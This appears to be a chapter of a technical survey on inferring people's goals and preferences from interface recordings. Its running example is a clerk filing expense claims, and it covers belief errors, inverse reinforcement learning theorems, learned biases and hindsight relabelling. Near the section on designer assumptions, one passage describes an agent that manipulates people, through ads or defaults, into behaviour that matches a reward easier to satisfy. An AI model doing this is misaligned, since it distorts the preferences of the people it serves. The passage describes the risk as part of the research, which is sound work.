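| Cut the second approval from three weeks to an hour | Continues | Stops splitting | Continues |
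| Abolish the second approval without telling her more about the form | Continues | Stops splitting | Stops splitting |

If the employer abolishes the approval and she stops splitting claims, it still won't know whether she was avoiding the delay or the scrutiny, because both are gone. Speeding up the approval changes only the delay, so if she stops splitting claims then, she was probably avoiding the delay.

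These predictions assume that she responds to the change, but habits can persist without a reason. Gray and Veksler showed this in an experiment in which 32 students programmed a simulated DVD recorder. The controls for hours, tens of minutes and minutes were in separate columns, with the start time in one row and the end time in another. Half the students had to press an extra button to unlock each column. This half mostly worked down the columns, setting the start hour and the end hour together. The others mostly set the whole start time and then the end time.

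After four television programmes, half of each group switched to the other version. Students who now had to unlock the columns changed their method almost immediately. Those who no longer had to unlock them kept working down the columns just as consistently as before, even though their original reason no longer applied.

During training, the extra buttons had added about 12.5 seconds per programme, but after the switch, the students who kept working down the columns were not measurably slower than those who had never had the buttons. The experiment therefore shows that people may keep a habit that doesn't slow them down, but not that they would keep one that does. If the clerk goes on using her spreadsheet, it matters how much time she still loses by doing so.

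The difference between the two groups also suggests that when a habit began may be better evidence of its cause than whether it lasted. If the clerk began splitting claims in the week the employer introduced the second approval, the approval is a likely cause, even if she keeps splitting them after the employer abolishes it.

Systems often change without a planned experiment. *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) tracked how often hospital staff used 10 workarounds and searched historical documents for incidents that affected those workarounds. Some remained stable, while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously. Staff seemed to adopt a workaround when they individually needed it, not because one person's discovery had spread through the group.

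A reward learner could use software updates and policy changes in the same way, if it had recordings of the same person before and after each change. Datasets of separate tasks from many annotators rarely show how one person's habits change when the system does.

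## What if the person was working towards the wrong goal?

The clerk charges her Brussels trip to project 417, which closed last month. She means every click and thinks the claim is correct. The recording therefore has none of the quick corrections that reveal many slips, and a single expense claim isn't enough to reveal a habit.

Her mistake comes from a false belief about the world. She could also have a false belief about how the software works. Suppose her hotel bill is for 80 pounds and she types 80 into the form, thinking it will convert the amount, but the form treats the figure as euros. Or she could misread an instruction, and file the May trip to Brussels when her manager asked her to file the March one.

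Each of these claims ends with the status "Submitted", so a filter that checks only the last screen would keep all three recordings. It would need a list of open projects to catch the closed project code, the manager's message to catch the misread instruction, and the hotel bill to catch the wrong amount.

Recordings that miss their stated goal can survive quality checks. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) sampled phone recordings from a collection that its makers had already filtered for errors, and still rejected 17% of the sample because the recorded actions didn't fulfil the task description. The paper also rejected about 5% of its web recordings, some for faulty screenshots. It doesn't report how many of the failures happened because the person misunderstood the task.

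### Inferring goals and beliefs together

A learner can allow for goal errors by treating the person's belief as a second unknown alongside the goal. If the two are independent beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal) · P(belief) · P(actions | goal, belief)

The last factor is the probability that someone with this goal and this belief would act as the person did.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner of this kind. It assumes that people follow the Boltzmann rule but calculate each action's value from their own beliefs, which may be false. It also assumes that temptation may lead them to give too much weight to rewards they can get soon. The learner infers their preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together.

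In one of their examples, a person walking through a small grid of streets takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. The person may have wanted noodles and believed the shop was open, or may have taken the long way to avoid passing a doughnut shop. The route suggests a strong liking for noodles if the person believed the shop was open, but provides no information about that liking if the person knew it was closed.

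Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this walk in their own words and sorted the answers into four types. The model and the people agreed on the three most likely types, with false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. In another experiment, a person chose a doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model still gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The walkers were invented and had no real preferences to recover, so these tests compare the model with human opinion.

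The closed project code resembles the closed noodle shop, except that the walker discovers the mistake on arrival and the clerk doesn't. A learner could compare two hypotheses about her:

- She wants the trip charged to 417 even though the project has closed, perhaps because the trip was part of its work.
- She wants the trip charged to an open project and believes that 417 is open.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that she wants to use the closed code. If she wants an open one, there is a 10% chance that she missed the news of the closure. The prior probabilities are then 0.02 for the first hypothesis and 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098 for the second. Under both, she chooses 417 over the open code 522 with a probability of 95%, so after one claim the odds are

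false belief : wants the closed code = (0.098 × 0.95) : (0.02 × 0.95) = 4.9 : 1

The two factors of 0.95 cancel, so her choice of code doesn't change the odds. They would still be 4.9 to 1 after ten such claims, provided nobody told her about the closure in the meantime.

A learner that assumes she knows about the closure leaves out the second hypothesis. It can explain her choice of 417 only as a misclick, which has a probability of 5%, or as a wish to use the closed code. After one claim, it favours the misclick by 2.6 to 1. After two, it favours the wish to use the closed code by about 7 to 1, and after ten, by more than 100 billion to 1.

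Other parts of the recording can distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose she opened the project list just before filing, and it showed "closed" next to 417. If this cuts the chance that she still believed 417 was open from 10% to 1%, the odds are about 2 to 1 that she wants the closed code. Suppose instead that the accounts department returns the claim with a note about the closure. If she is 95% likely to switch to 522 under the false-belief hypothesis and 5% likely under the other, a switch raises the odds of a false belief to about 93 to 1. But a recording that stops at "Submitted" wouldn't include her response.

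*MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions about people searching for objects, relies on the same link between goals and beliefs. If someone is looking for an object and opens a container that doesn't hold it, they must have a false belief about where it is. If they are looking for something else, opening that container may reflect a true belief.

Assuming that the person is well informed can also mislead a learner about the world. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for inferring goals and beliefs together, then simplifies it by assuming that the person knows the environment perfectly. An observer who is unsure about the environment can then learn about it from the person's actions. A learner that made this assumption and didn't know whether project 417 was open would take the clerk's charge as a sign that it was.

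### When the person misunderstands the controls

The hotel bill needs a different treatment, because the clerk is wrong about what her own action will do. In the usual formula for the value of an action, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

R is the reward, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from the new state. IRL algorithms normally use the real probabilities for T. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses the person's expectations instead. At an exchange rate of 1.15 euros to the pound, the clerk expects that typing 80 will get her 92 euros. Given that expectation, typing 80 is the best action for someone who wants a full refund, although it will actually leave her 12 euros short.

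The learner now has two unknowns, the person's reward and her expectations about what her actions will do. Reddy and colleagues first observed the person on training tasks with known rewards and looked for the expectations that made her actions most probable. They then held those expectations fixed and inferred the reward on new tasks. One training task isn't enough, because the learner could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person thinks every action leads straight to the target.

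They tested reward inference on a simulated user moving around a 49-square grid with mixed-up direction buttons. For example, pressing "left" moved the user down. Standard IRL failed to recover the reward from this user's runs, but IRL that used the learned expectations recovered it accurately. A method that estimated rewards and expectations together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

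The researchers then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander. Like the players in Hong and colleagues' study, they seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed. Their actions best matched those of someone expecting a slower game. A program used these inferred expectations to work out where each player expected the craft to go next, and chose the control that would take it there. With this help, the players' rate of successful landings rose significantly. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The human study shows that the inferred expectations were useful for helping players, but it didn't test whether they led to the right reward.

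The clerk's training tasks could be practice claims with known correct entries. If she leaves pounds unconverted on those, the learner can interpret the 80 on her real claim correctly. But the method assumes her expectations stay the same, and she might correct them after one underpayment. The models of expectations were also small. They had at most seven parameters for the tasks with continuous movement, and an expenses system has many more rules than that.

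### When the person plans badly

A person can also plan badly despite having all the facts. Suppose the expenses system locks a claim once the clerk submits it. She knows this, but submits early to get the approval started, without thinking ahead to the hotel bill that hasn't arrived yet. Her claim is missing the hotel bill, though she wanted it to be complete.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled people who look only a limited way ahead. Their simulated planner draws a random search budget, the maximum number of future states it can consider. It searches for a promising route within that budget, follows it, and plans again when the route ends or something unexpected happens. This model randomizes the planning, whereas the Boltzmann model randomizes each action.

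To infer a goal, their algorithm keeps many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As it observes new actions, it extends the plans and gives more weight to the guesses that fit them. It can therefore favour a goal that the person never reaches. Some earlier methods couldn't infer a goal after an irreversible failure because they assumed that every goal remained achievable.

One test used a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one run, the agent wanted the blue gem but used its first key on a nearby door without realising that it needed two other keys. The plan failed, but the algorithm still inferred that the blue gem was the goal.

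Eight people guessed the agent's goal at several points in ten runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with the algorithm's and at 0.51 with those of an IRL method that used the Boltzmann model. In one run, the agent turned back to fetch a key it needed for the blue gem, but the IRL method still rated the yellow gem as more likely. Under the Boltzmann model, an agent is fairly likely to undo earlier steps by chance, so turning back was weak evidence of a different goal.

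Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the algorithm on runs by five people. Three quarters of the way through each run, it ranked the right goal first in 79% of cases in the maze, which had three possible goals, and in 73% of cases in a game of spelling words with blocks, which had five. The algorithm needs a finite list of possible goals and an exact model of the environment. In the expenses system, somebody would have to put a complete claim on the list of goals before the algorithm could infer that the clerk wanted one.

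### What infants copy

Evans and Zhi-Xuan's teams both compared their models with human judgements of intent, and people seem to begin making such judgements very early. In Meltzoff (1995), *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, 18-month-old children watched an adult try and fail three times to do something, such as hang a loop on a prong. The children then hung the loop on the prong as often as children who had watched the adult succeed. In a second experiment, children watched either a person or a mechanical device with pincers make the same failed attempt to pull a toy dumbbell apart. Those who watched the device pulled the toy apart less often than those who watched the person.

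Accidents give similar results. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) showed 20 infants pairs of actions that together produced an interesting effect. An adult said "There!" after intentional actions and "Woops!" after accidental ones. The infants imitated almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones.

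Meltzoff's result may have a simpler explanation, which is that seeing a loop held next to a prong prompts infants to hang it up, whatever the adult wants. *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2002) tested this by showing some infants only how the objects looked before and after the action, while a screen hid the adult's movements. Others saw the relevant parts placed close together, but no attempt to join them. Within 20 seconds, both groups performed the intended act as often as infants who had seen a failed or successful attempt. Infants who had seen a success performed it more often only when the researchers counted just each infant's first action.

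A learner could take the same shortcut with software. It could guess from an empty field labelled "Project code" that the clerk wanted to enter a code, without understanding which project she wanted to charge. The infant studies also don't cover her kind of error. Meltzoff's adult visibly failed and Carpenter's adult said "Woops!", but the clerk would say "There!" as she submitted the claim.

### Reading intent from interface recordings

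Berkovitch and colleagues reversed the usual task of a computer-use agent by having a person or model watch a recording and write the instruction behind it. Two descriptions match if any reasonable way of fulfilling one would also fulfil the other. "Find a large dining table" matches "Find a dining table for 10-12 people" if the shop counts that size as large.

In the original study, two language researchers each described 50 web recordings and 50 phone recordings. On average, their descriptions matched the original task in 80% of the web cases and 76% of the phone cases. Their descriptions matched each other in 81% of the web cases and 94% of the phone cases. In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) incorrectly cite the 80% and 76% figures as the rate at which people's descriptions matched each other, and suggest that these figures may be a practical upper limit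 for the task.

On phones, the observers agreed with each other more often than they were right. They agreed on the wrong task mainly when the phone was already in the state the task required. If the task was "Turn WiFi on" and WiFi was already on, the recording showed only a visit to the settings page, and the observers described the task as showing the settings. On the web, one person had to book a truck with 12-inch wheels and chose the only such truck available, which was also the cheapest. Both observers concluded that the person wanted the cheapest truck.

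The two models tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, scored at best 58% on the web and 59% on phones. Newer models should do better, but nothing on the screen shows them the reason for choosing the truck either.

The test also excludes goal errors by design. Berkovitch and colleagues assume that each recording fulfils the person's intent, and they count any description that the recording doesn't fulfil as wrong. If a model wrote "Charge the trip to an open project" for the clerk's recording, the description would match her intent but be counted as wrong.

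Cohen and colleagues worked with models small enough to run on a phone. One model summarises each step, using the screens before and after it for context, and another combines the summaries into a statement of the user's intent. The first model tended to speculate about the user's purpose, so they gave it a separate field for speculation and deleted what it wrote there. A small model using this method did better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on web recordings.

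They also removed any detail from the correct training answers that didn't appear in the summaries, because otherwise the model learned to invent details. In one of their examples, the instruction is to delete all emails from a certain sender, but there are none, so the recording can't show that the person wanted to delete anything. Removing such details makes a model more faithful to the recording, but it also teaches the model to leave out the parts of an intent that had no visible effect.

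More recent work uses recordings closer to ordinary use. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, started from raw screenshots and input with no task descriptions. They cut up recordings of people at work and mixed the pieces to imitate multitasking. Their system sorted the activities back into the right tasks with a score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It also recovered 74.9% of the recorded steps, compared with 30.3% for the best earlier method. Both measures concern what people did, so the system could score well on both with the clerk's recording and still describe her objective as charging the trip to project 417.

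The data in *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) include logs from 90 phone users who, whenever they switched apps, wrote a short statement of what they were trying to do. The researchers then used language models to generate many more intentions and actions, bringing the total to 72,511 intentions. The users' own statements are better evidence of intent than an observer's guess, but people tend to leave out what they take for granted. The clerk might write "charge the trip to the Brussels project" without mentioning that she thinks the project is open.

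*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can predict what a user will want next. Its correct answers are the intentions that at least two of three annotators inferred. The phone results from Berkovitch and colleagues are a reason to treat these answers with caution, because observers who see the same screens can agree on a wrong answer.

### Rewriting the task to fit the recording

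Hindsight relabelling means changing a task's description afterwards to fit what the person or agent did, as ANCHOR does when it rewrites tasks. Developers do this to avoid wasting data, because a failed attempt at one task is often a good example of another. If a person worked towards the wrong goal, relabelling turns their recording into a correct demonstration of the goal they pursued.

| What the clerk meant or had to do | What she did | Rewritten task | What the new description leaves out |
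|---|---|---|---|
| File the March trip | Filed the May trip | "File the May trip" | She misread the month |
| Claim a hotel bill of 80 pounds | Entered 80 euros | "Enter 80 euros for the hotel" | The amount is too low |
| Charge the trip to an open project | Charged it to 417 | "Charge the trip to project 417" | The project has to be open |

Precise descriptions like these do limited harm in imitation learning. An agent trained on the first row learns how to file the May trip when asked, which is a useful skill.

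A vaguer description can be worse. "File the claim for the Brussels trip" fits both the recording in the third row and a correct run. An agent trained on that pair may learn to charge Brussels trips to 417 without being asked. With the precise description, someone with a list of closed projects could at least search the data for the code.

The danger is greater for a learner that treats the rewritten task as evidence of what the clerk wanted. In the earlier calculation, the odds were 4.9 to 1 that she had a false belief. If the learner takes "Charge the trip to project 417" as her goal, it rules out a false belief before using any of her other actions as evidence.

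Relabelling can also make a dataset look cleaner than it is. Suppose 8 of 100 claims go to closed projects. A checker with the original instruction and a list of open projects would reject those 8. If a model first rewrites each task to match its recording, the checker rejects none, although the clicks are the same. Developers can avoid this by checking recordings against the original instruction first, and by using rewritten tasks only to train the policy, not to learn the reward.

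Recordings of daily work usually have no original instruction to check against. When interpreting single clicks, Jiang and colleagues' system uses the next screenshot only to identify what changed, "not to impute retroactive intent". A similar rule for whole tasks would base the description on what came before the work, such as the manager's email about the March trip, and leave the goal uncertain when there is no such record.

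## Can behaviour alone separate errors from preferences?

To tell the clerk's errors from her preferences, a learner has so far needed something besides her clicks, such as a list of open projects or her reason for splitting claims. Even a very large collection of recordings can't replace this extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even if a learner knew what a person would do in every possible situation, that behaviour would be compatible with any reward function.

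### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward R represents what she wants. The planner p is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her skill, beliefs, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward gives her policy π:

p(R) = π

The learner is given π and has to infer both p and R, which is like recovering two numbers from their sum. At least four pairs of p and R explain why the clerk splits every large claim.

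| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Perfect: always takes the action with the highest reward | Splitting scores 1, filing whole scores 0 |
| Perverse: always takes the action with the lowest reward | Splitting scores −1, filing whole scores 0 |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward and follows built-in habits | Everything scores 0 |
| Competent, but keeps a habit after the reason for it has gone | Splitting scores 0, filing whole scores 1 |

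An agent that maximised the first reward would split her claims. With the second or fourth it would file them whole, and with the third it would have no reason to do either.

Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because every reward function can be paired with a planner that always produces the observed policy π, regardless of the reward. Each such pair fits the behaviour perfectly.

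This ignorance can lead to large losses. If rewards range from −1 to 1, an agent could lose 2 compared with the better choice, whether it splits the claim or files it whole. Tossing a coin would lose 1 on average, whichever choice is better. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that in any environment, whatever the agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

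Recordings from varied environments can help when the learner already knows how the person plans. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that such recordings can guarantee transfer of the learned reward even when they don't fully identify it. Varied recordings don't help when the planner is unknown. If the employer speeds up the second approval and the clerk stops splitting claims, the clerk's behaviour fits both a sensible planner who wants quick repayment and a perverse planner who wants slow repayment.

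### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

A clerk who wants slow repayment and always fails to get it is an absurd explanation, and the usual way to exclude absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then compare the true pair with the odd ones in three steps:

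1. A program that produces the true planner and reward can also produce the behaviour, with one short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward.
2. A few more instructions turn the behaviour into an odd pair. One way is to write a planner that always returns π and set the reward to 0. Another is to write a reward that pays 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and add a planner that maximises it.
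3. The odd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the true one.

In symbols, K(odd pair) ≤ K(true pair) + c, where K is the length of the shortest program and c is the length of the extra instructions. The perverse pair is even easier to build, because it only requires flipping the reward's sign and having the planner flip it back. A preference for simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what the clerk wants from its exact opposite. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

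The proof shows that the odd pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair, but not that the true pair is much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but present this as a conjecture. The true pair must include the strength of each bias in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair has to separate that effect from people's real liking for chocolate, whereas the indifferent pair only has to reproduce what they paid. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so specifying any particular division into bias and preference takes additional information.

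These points show that the true pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour. If people pursue aims with imperfect planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain the true planner and reward. An indifferent pair would then be slightly longer, because it would first have to compute the behaviour from that planner and reward.

But the true pair would be shorter by at most the few instructions in c, and the choice of programming language could reverse that. In a language with a built-in command for minimising but none for maximising, the perverse pair might be shorter. A designer who rejects such a language for that reason has already assumed that people try to get what they want.

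### What the theorem leaves open

A learner can still predict the clerk's clicks, since every pair gives the same predictions. But an agent that has to improve on her methods needs to know which parts of her behaviour she would want it to keep.

The theorem also covers only behaviour, so evidence about how a person reached a decision could help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only four tens would beat her hand, and Bob has been playing confidently. She calls his bet, which fits two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win money and think, from the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens.

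If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But anyone reading the code would have to assume that a variable called "card estimate" really holds an estimate based on the cards. In practice, people would judge Alice by what she did when she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such judgements already depend on many assumptions about people.

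The clerk could explain her reasoning, but her explanation is also behaviour, and a planner that gives misleading explanations could produce the same words. People's assessments of their own values also vary with details as minor as question order. Asking her still makes sense if the designer assumes that her answers are mostly honest and well informed.

Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative assumptions" to mean beliefs about the planner or reward that can't be inferred from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions will be enough and that the rest can be learned from data.

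### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much about a person's biases can be learned from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That assumption isn't enough by itself, because a planner that works against its own goals can also be consistent. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

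Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. When some rewards were known, they first adjusted the network until it reproduced the person's behaviour on those tasks. They then held the network constant and adjusted the reward for each remaining task until the network's output matched the person's behaviour. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent. They used this network to make a first estimate of the rewards, then adjusted the network and rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

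The experiments simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in small grids. One was optimal and five had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were the same demonstrators with Boltzmann noise. Each method's score was the share of the maximum true reward that an agent could collect by planning perfectly for the inferred reward.

| How the learner treats the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum reward |
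|---|---:|
| Assumes perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choices | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, without either further assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. For the optimal demonstrator, this learner predicted 72.4% of actions correctly in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started from an optimal planner. Although it predicted behaviour better, the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Testing a learner on held-out recordings of the clerk could therefore mislead us about how well it has learned her preferences.

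Shah and colleagues were disappointed with their results because the neural network planned imprecisely. When they replaced it with an exact planning calculation, the share of reward recovered from the optimal demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98.1%. They concluded that the loss from using a network is much larger than the benefit of learning the demonstrator's bias. Their results support this for demonstrators without random noise. But for an otherwise unbiased demonstrator with Boltzmann noise, the exact calculation recovered 8.7%, while the planner learned from known rewards recovered 91.4%.

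*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by leaving out the planner. It trains a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using tasks whose rewards are known. On Shah and colleagues' test, the method performed close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrations only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. An agent trained on the inferred reward closed about 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward, while agents that imitated the gestures made no progress.

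The method needs a lot of labelled data, and the person's behaviour must be of the same kind in training and in use. The main robot experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations each, agents on the picking task closed about 2% of the distance when the demonstrations circled a wrong position. Where the labelled situations didn't cover everything an agent might do, the network sometimes inferred a reward that the agent could exploit without doing the task.

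The labelled data for the clerk could come from practice claims. These would probably show how she misreads the form, but not why she splits claims, because a practice claim involves no card bill to pay and no approver to avoid. The researchers would also have to assume that she adopts the goal they set, when she may only want to finish the exercise. *Human irrationality* gives a similar reason for using simulated people, which is that experimenters may never find out they are wrong about what their subjects want.

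### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

A biased person's preferences can be easier to learn than a rational person's, as long as the learner knows the bias. *Human irrationality* illustrates this with a simulated driver merging between two cars. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges the same way however much they care about speed, so the merge doesn't reveal that preference. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by going off the road if they care a lot about speed, and merges normally if they care less.

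The learner had to choose among four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the learner's average score was equivalent to giving the true reward a probability of 25%, which is no better than guessing. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the score was equivalent to a probability of 50%.

The clerk could reveal a preference in the same way by submitting a claim before her hotel bill arrives. Suppose the accounts department returns incomplete claims, so submitting early delays repayment. A clerk who thinks ahead will wait for the bill however much she wants quick repayment. A short-sighted clerk will submit early if she wants quick repayment and wait if she doesn't. If the learner knows she is short-sighted, an early claim shows that she wants to be repaid quickly. If it assumes she thinks ahead, it may conclude that she doesn't want to be repaid for the hotel.

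The paper measures what behaviour reveals by the reduction in uncertainty H about the reward:

I(reward; behaviour) = H(reward) − H(reward | behaviour)

If the two preferences are equally likely, this is 0 for the clerk who thinks ahead and ln 2, the maximum, for the short-sighted one. The paper proves that environments of any size exist in which perfect behaviour reveals nothing about the reward and some irrational behaviour reveals it completely. The proof allows contrived kinds of irrationality, but simulations of common kinds also showed the advantage. In random environments, every bias tested, except one based on loss aversion, could make the reward easier to infer than perfect choices did.

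This advantage disappears if the learner wrongly assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator, which can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior probabilities. But a roughly correct model was often good enough. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength, or that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choices.

Harmless habits can also help identify a goal. *GRAIL* (2026) studied simulated agents that consistently preferred one of several equally short paths to a goal. A method that treated all the shortest paths alike could fail to distinguish two goals. Methods that learned a separate policy for each goal, from ten examples, identified the goals perfectly after seeing 20–40% of a path. But those examples were labelled with the correct goal, unlike the clerk's recordings.

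### Could a language model supply the assumptions?

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. Yet people often agree about what someone wants and where that person has gone wrong, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. Language models might pick up those assumptions because they learn from text in which people explain one another's actions.

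Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested this in two ways. They first asked models to predict people's choices between gambles, using 9,831 problems from an existing dataset. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

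In the second test, models compared 47 choices between sets of sweets and judged which ones suggested a stronger liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, because both tend to interpret others' choices as rational. So the models had learned people's shared assumptions, including the often mistaken one that choices are rational. Such a model might infer that the clerk splits claims because she wants to, even if she does it out of habit.

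The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models answer preference tasks more like humans do, while advanced large models often answer belief tasks rationally. These results concern the models' own answers and don't show whether they can recognise other people's biases.

Several projects use language models to supply part of the missing knowledge. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide what the reward should depend on. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", the model marks the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand as relevant, and training penalises a reward that changes with anything else. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combined language and demonstrations, and used up to 4.7 times less data.

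It still assumes a noisily rational demonstrator. If an instruction is vague, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests an instruction that would explain the difference. In the clerk's case, this could turn a habit of using a spreadsheet into an instruction to use one.

A language model can also replace the planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together, and the robot doesn't know the person's goal. The model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal, then compares the predictions with the person's actions. If it predicts more rational behaviour than the person shows, it will treat some mistakes as evidence of a different goal.

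*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to judge the errors themselves. It estimates the probability D that a bias influenced a choice, and converts it into the rationality parameter for that choice:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ and k set where and how sharply β falls. The paper applies this to comparisons of AI outputs, but notes that it could extend to demonstrations. Suppose k = 10 and θ = 0.5, and the language model gives each of the clerk's 95 split claims a 90% probability of bias and each of her five whole claims 10%. The splits then have a β of 0.02 and the whole claims 0.98. The reward that best fits all 100 claims is 1.57 higher for filing whole, whereas with β = 1 throughout it was 2.94 higher for splitting. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the reversal comes from the language model's bias probabilities.

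The judge in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* also needed correcting. For some biases it tended to misidentify which answer was biased, so the paper used 20 labelled examples per bias to find out when to reverse the judge's verdicts. Those labels came from questions with known correct answers, but there is no known correct answer to whether the clerk should prefer her spreadsheet.

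### What a designer has to state

Any choice of algorithm includes these assumptions, whether or not the designer documents them. At least five of them affect the split between errors and preferences.

| Assumption to state | How it affects the split claims |
|---|---|
| Whether people generally pursue what they value | If they do, the learner can reject the perverse planner |
| Which errors are possible, and how common they are | If the model has no place for habit, regular splitting looks like a preference |
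| What the reward can depend on | If it can depend on money and waiting time but not on the number of claims, splitting must be a means or an error |
| Where the person plans in the same way | This determines whether practice claims are evidence about real ones |
| How much weight explanations and rules have | This decides what happens when the clerk's account or her employer's policy conflicts with the clicks |

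*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers goals as open-ended computer programs instead of picking them from a fixed list, and models limits on the person's planning. These programs can express goals that nobody thought to list, but they also give the learner more ways to explain an error as something the person wanted. The learner still has to choose whether to treat the behaviour as an error or a preference.

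Accurate predictions can't prove that the assumptions are right, since the learner with 72.4% accuracy still inferred almost worthless rewards. The clerk and her employer may be able to spot a wrong assumption, but only if the designer tells them what the assumptions are.

The designer also has to decide how to treat behaviour that the agent has influenced. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They show that an agent maximising an uncertain reward can gain by changing a person so that she acts on a reward that is easier to satisfy. An expenses agent might start splitting large claims by default. If the clerk accepts the default because she is busy, the next recordings will show her splitting every large claim, and a learner that ignores the agent's influence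 will become more confident that she prefers to split them.

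## What extra information lets a learner do better than its demonstrators?

Someone in the accounts department could watch two of the clerk's recordings and judge which shows better work. That judgement can help a learner discover that something she does all the time is a bad idea, which it can't learn from her clicks alone. The learner can also compare her with colleagues, study claims that went wrong, or use what people say and write about the work.

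### Ranked recordings

Standard IRL looks for a reward that makes the recordings look nearly optimal, so an agent trained on it seldom does much better than the person who made them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which instead looks for a reward that explains why some recordings rank above others. If the ranking runs from terrible to mediocre, the reward may also indicate what good performance would look like.

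T-REX uses a neural network that gives each state s a reward r(s). Adding up these rewards over a run τ gives its total, R(τ). The probability that run B ranks above run A is then

P(B above A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Training adjusts the network to minimise −log P(B above A), summed over pairs in which B ranks higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward.

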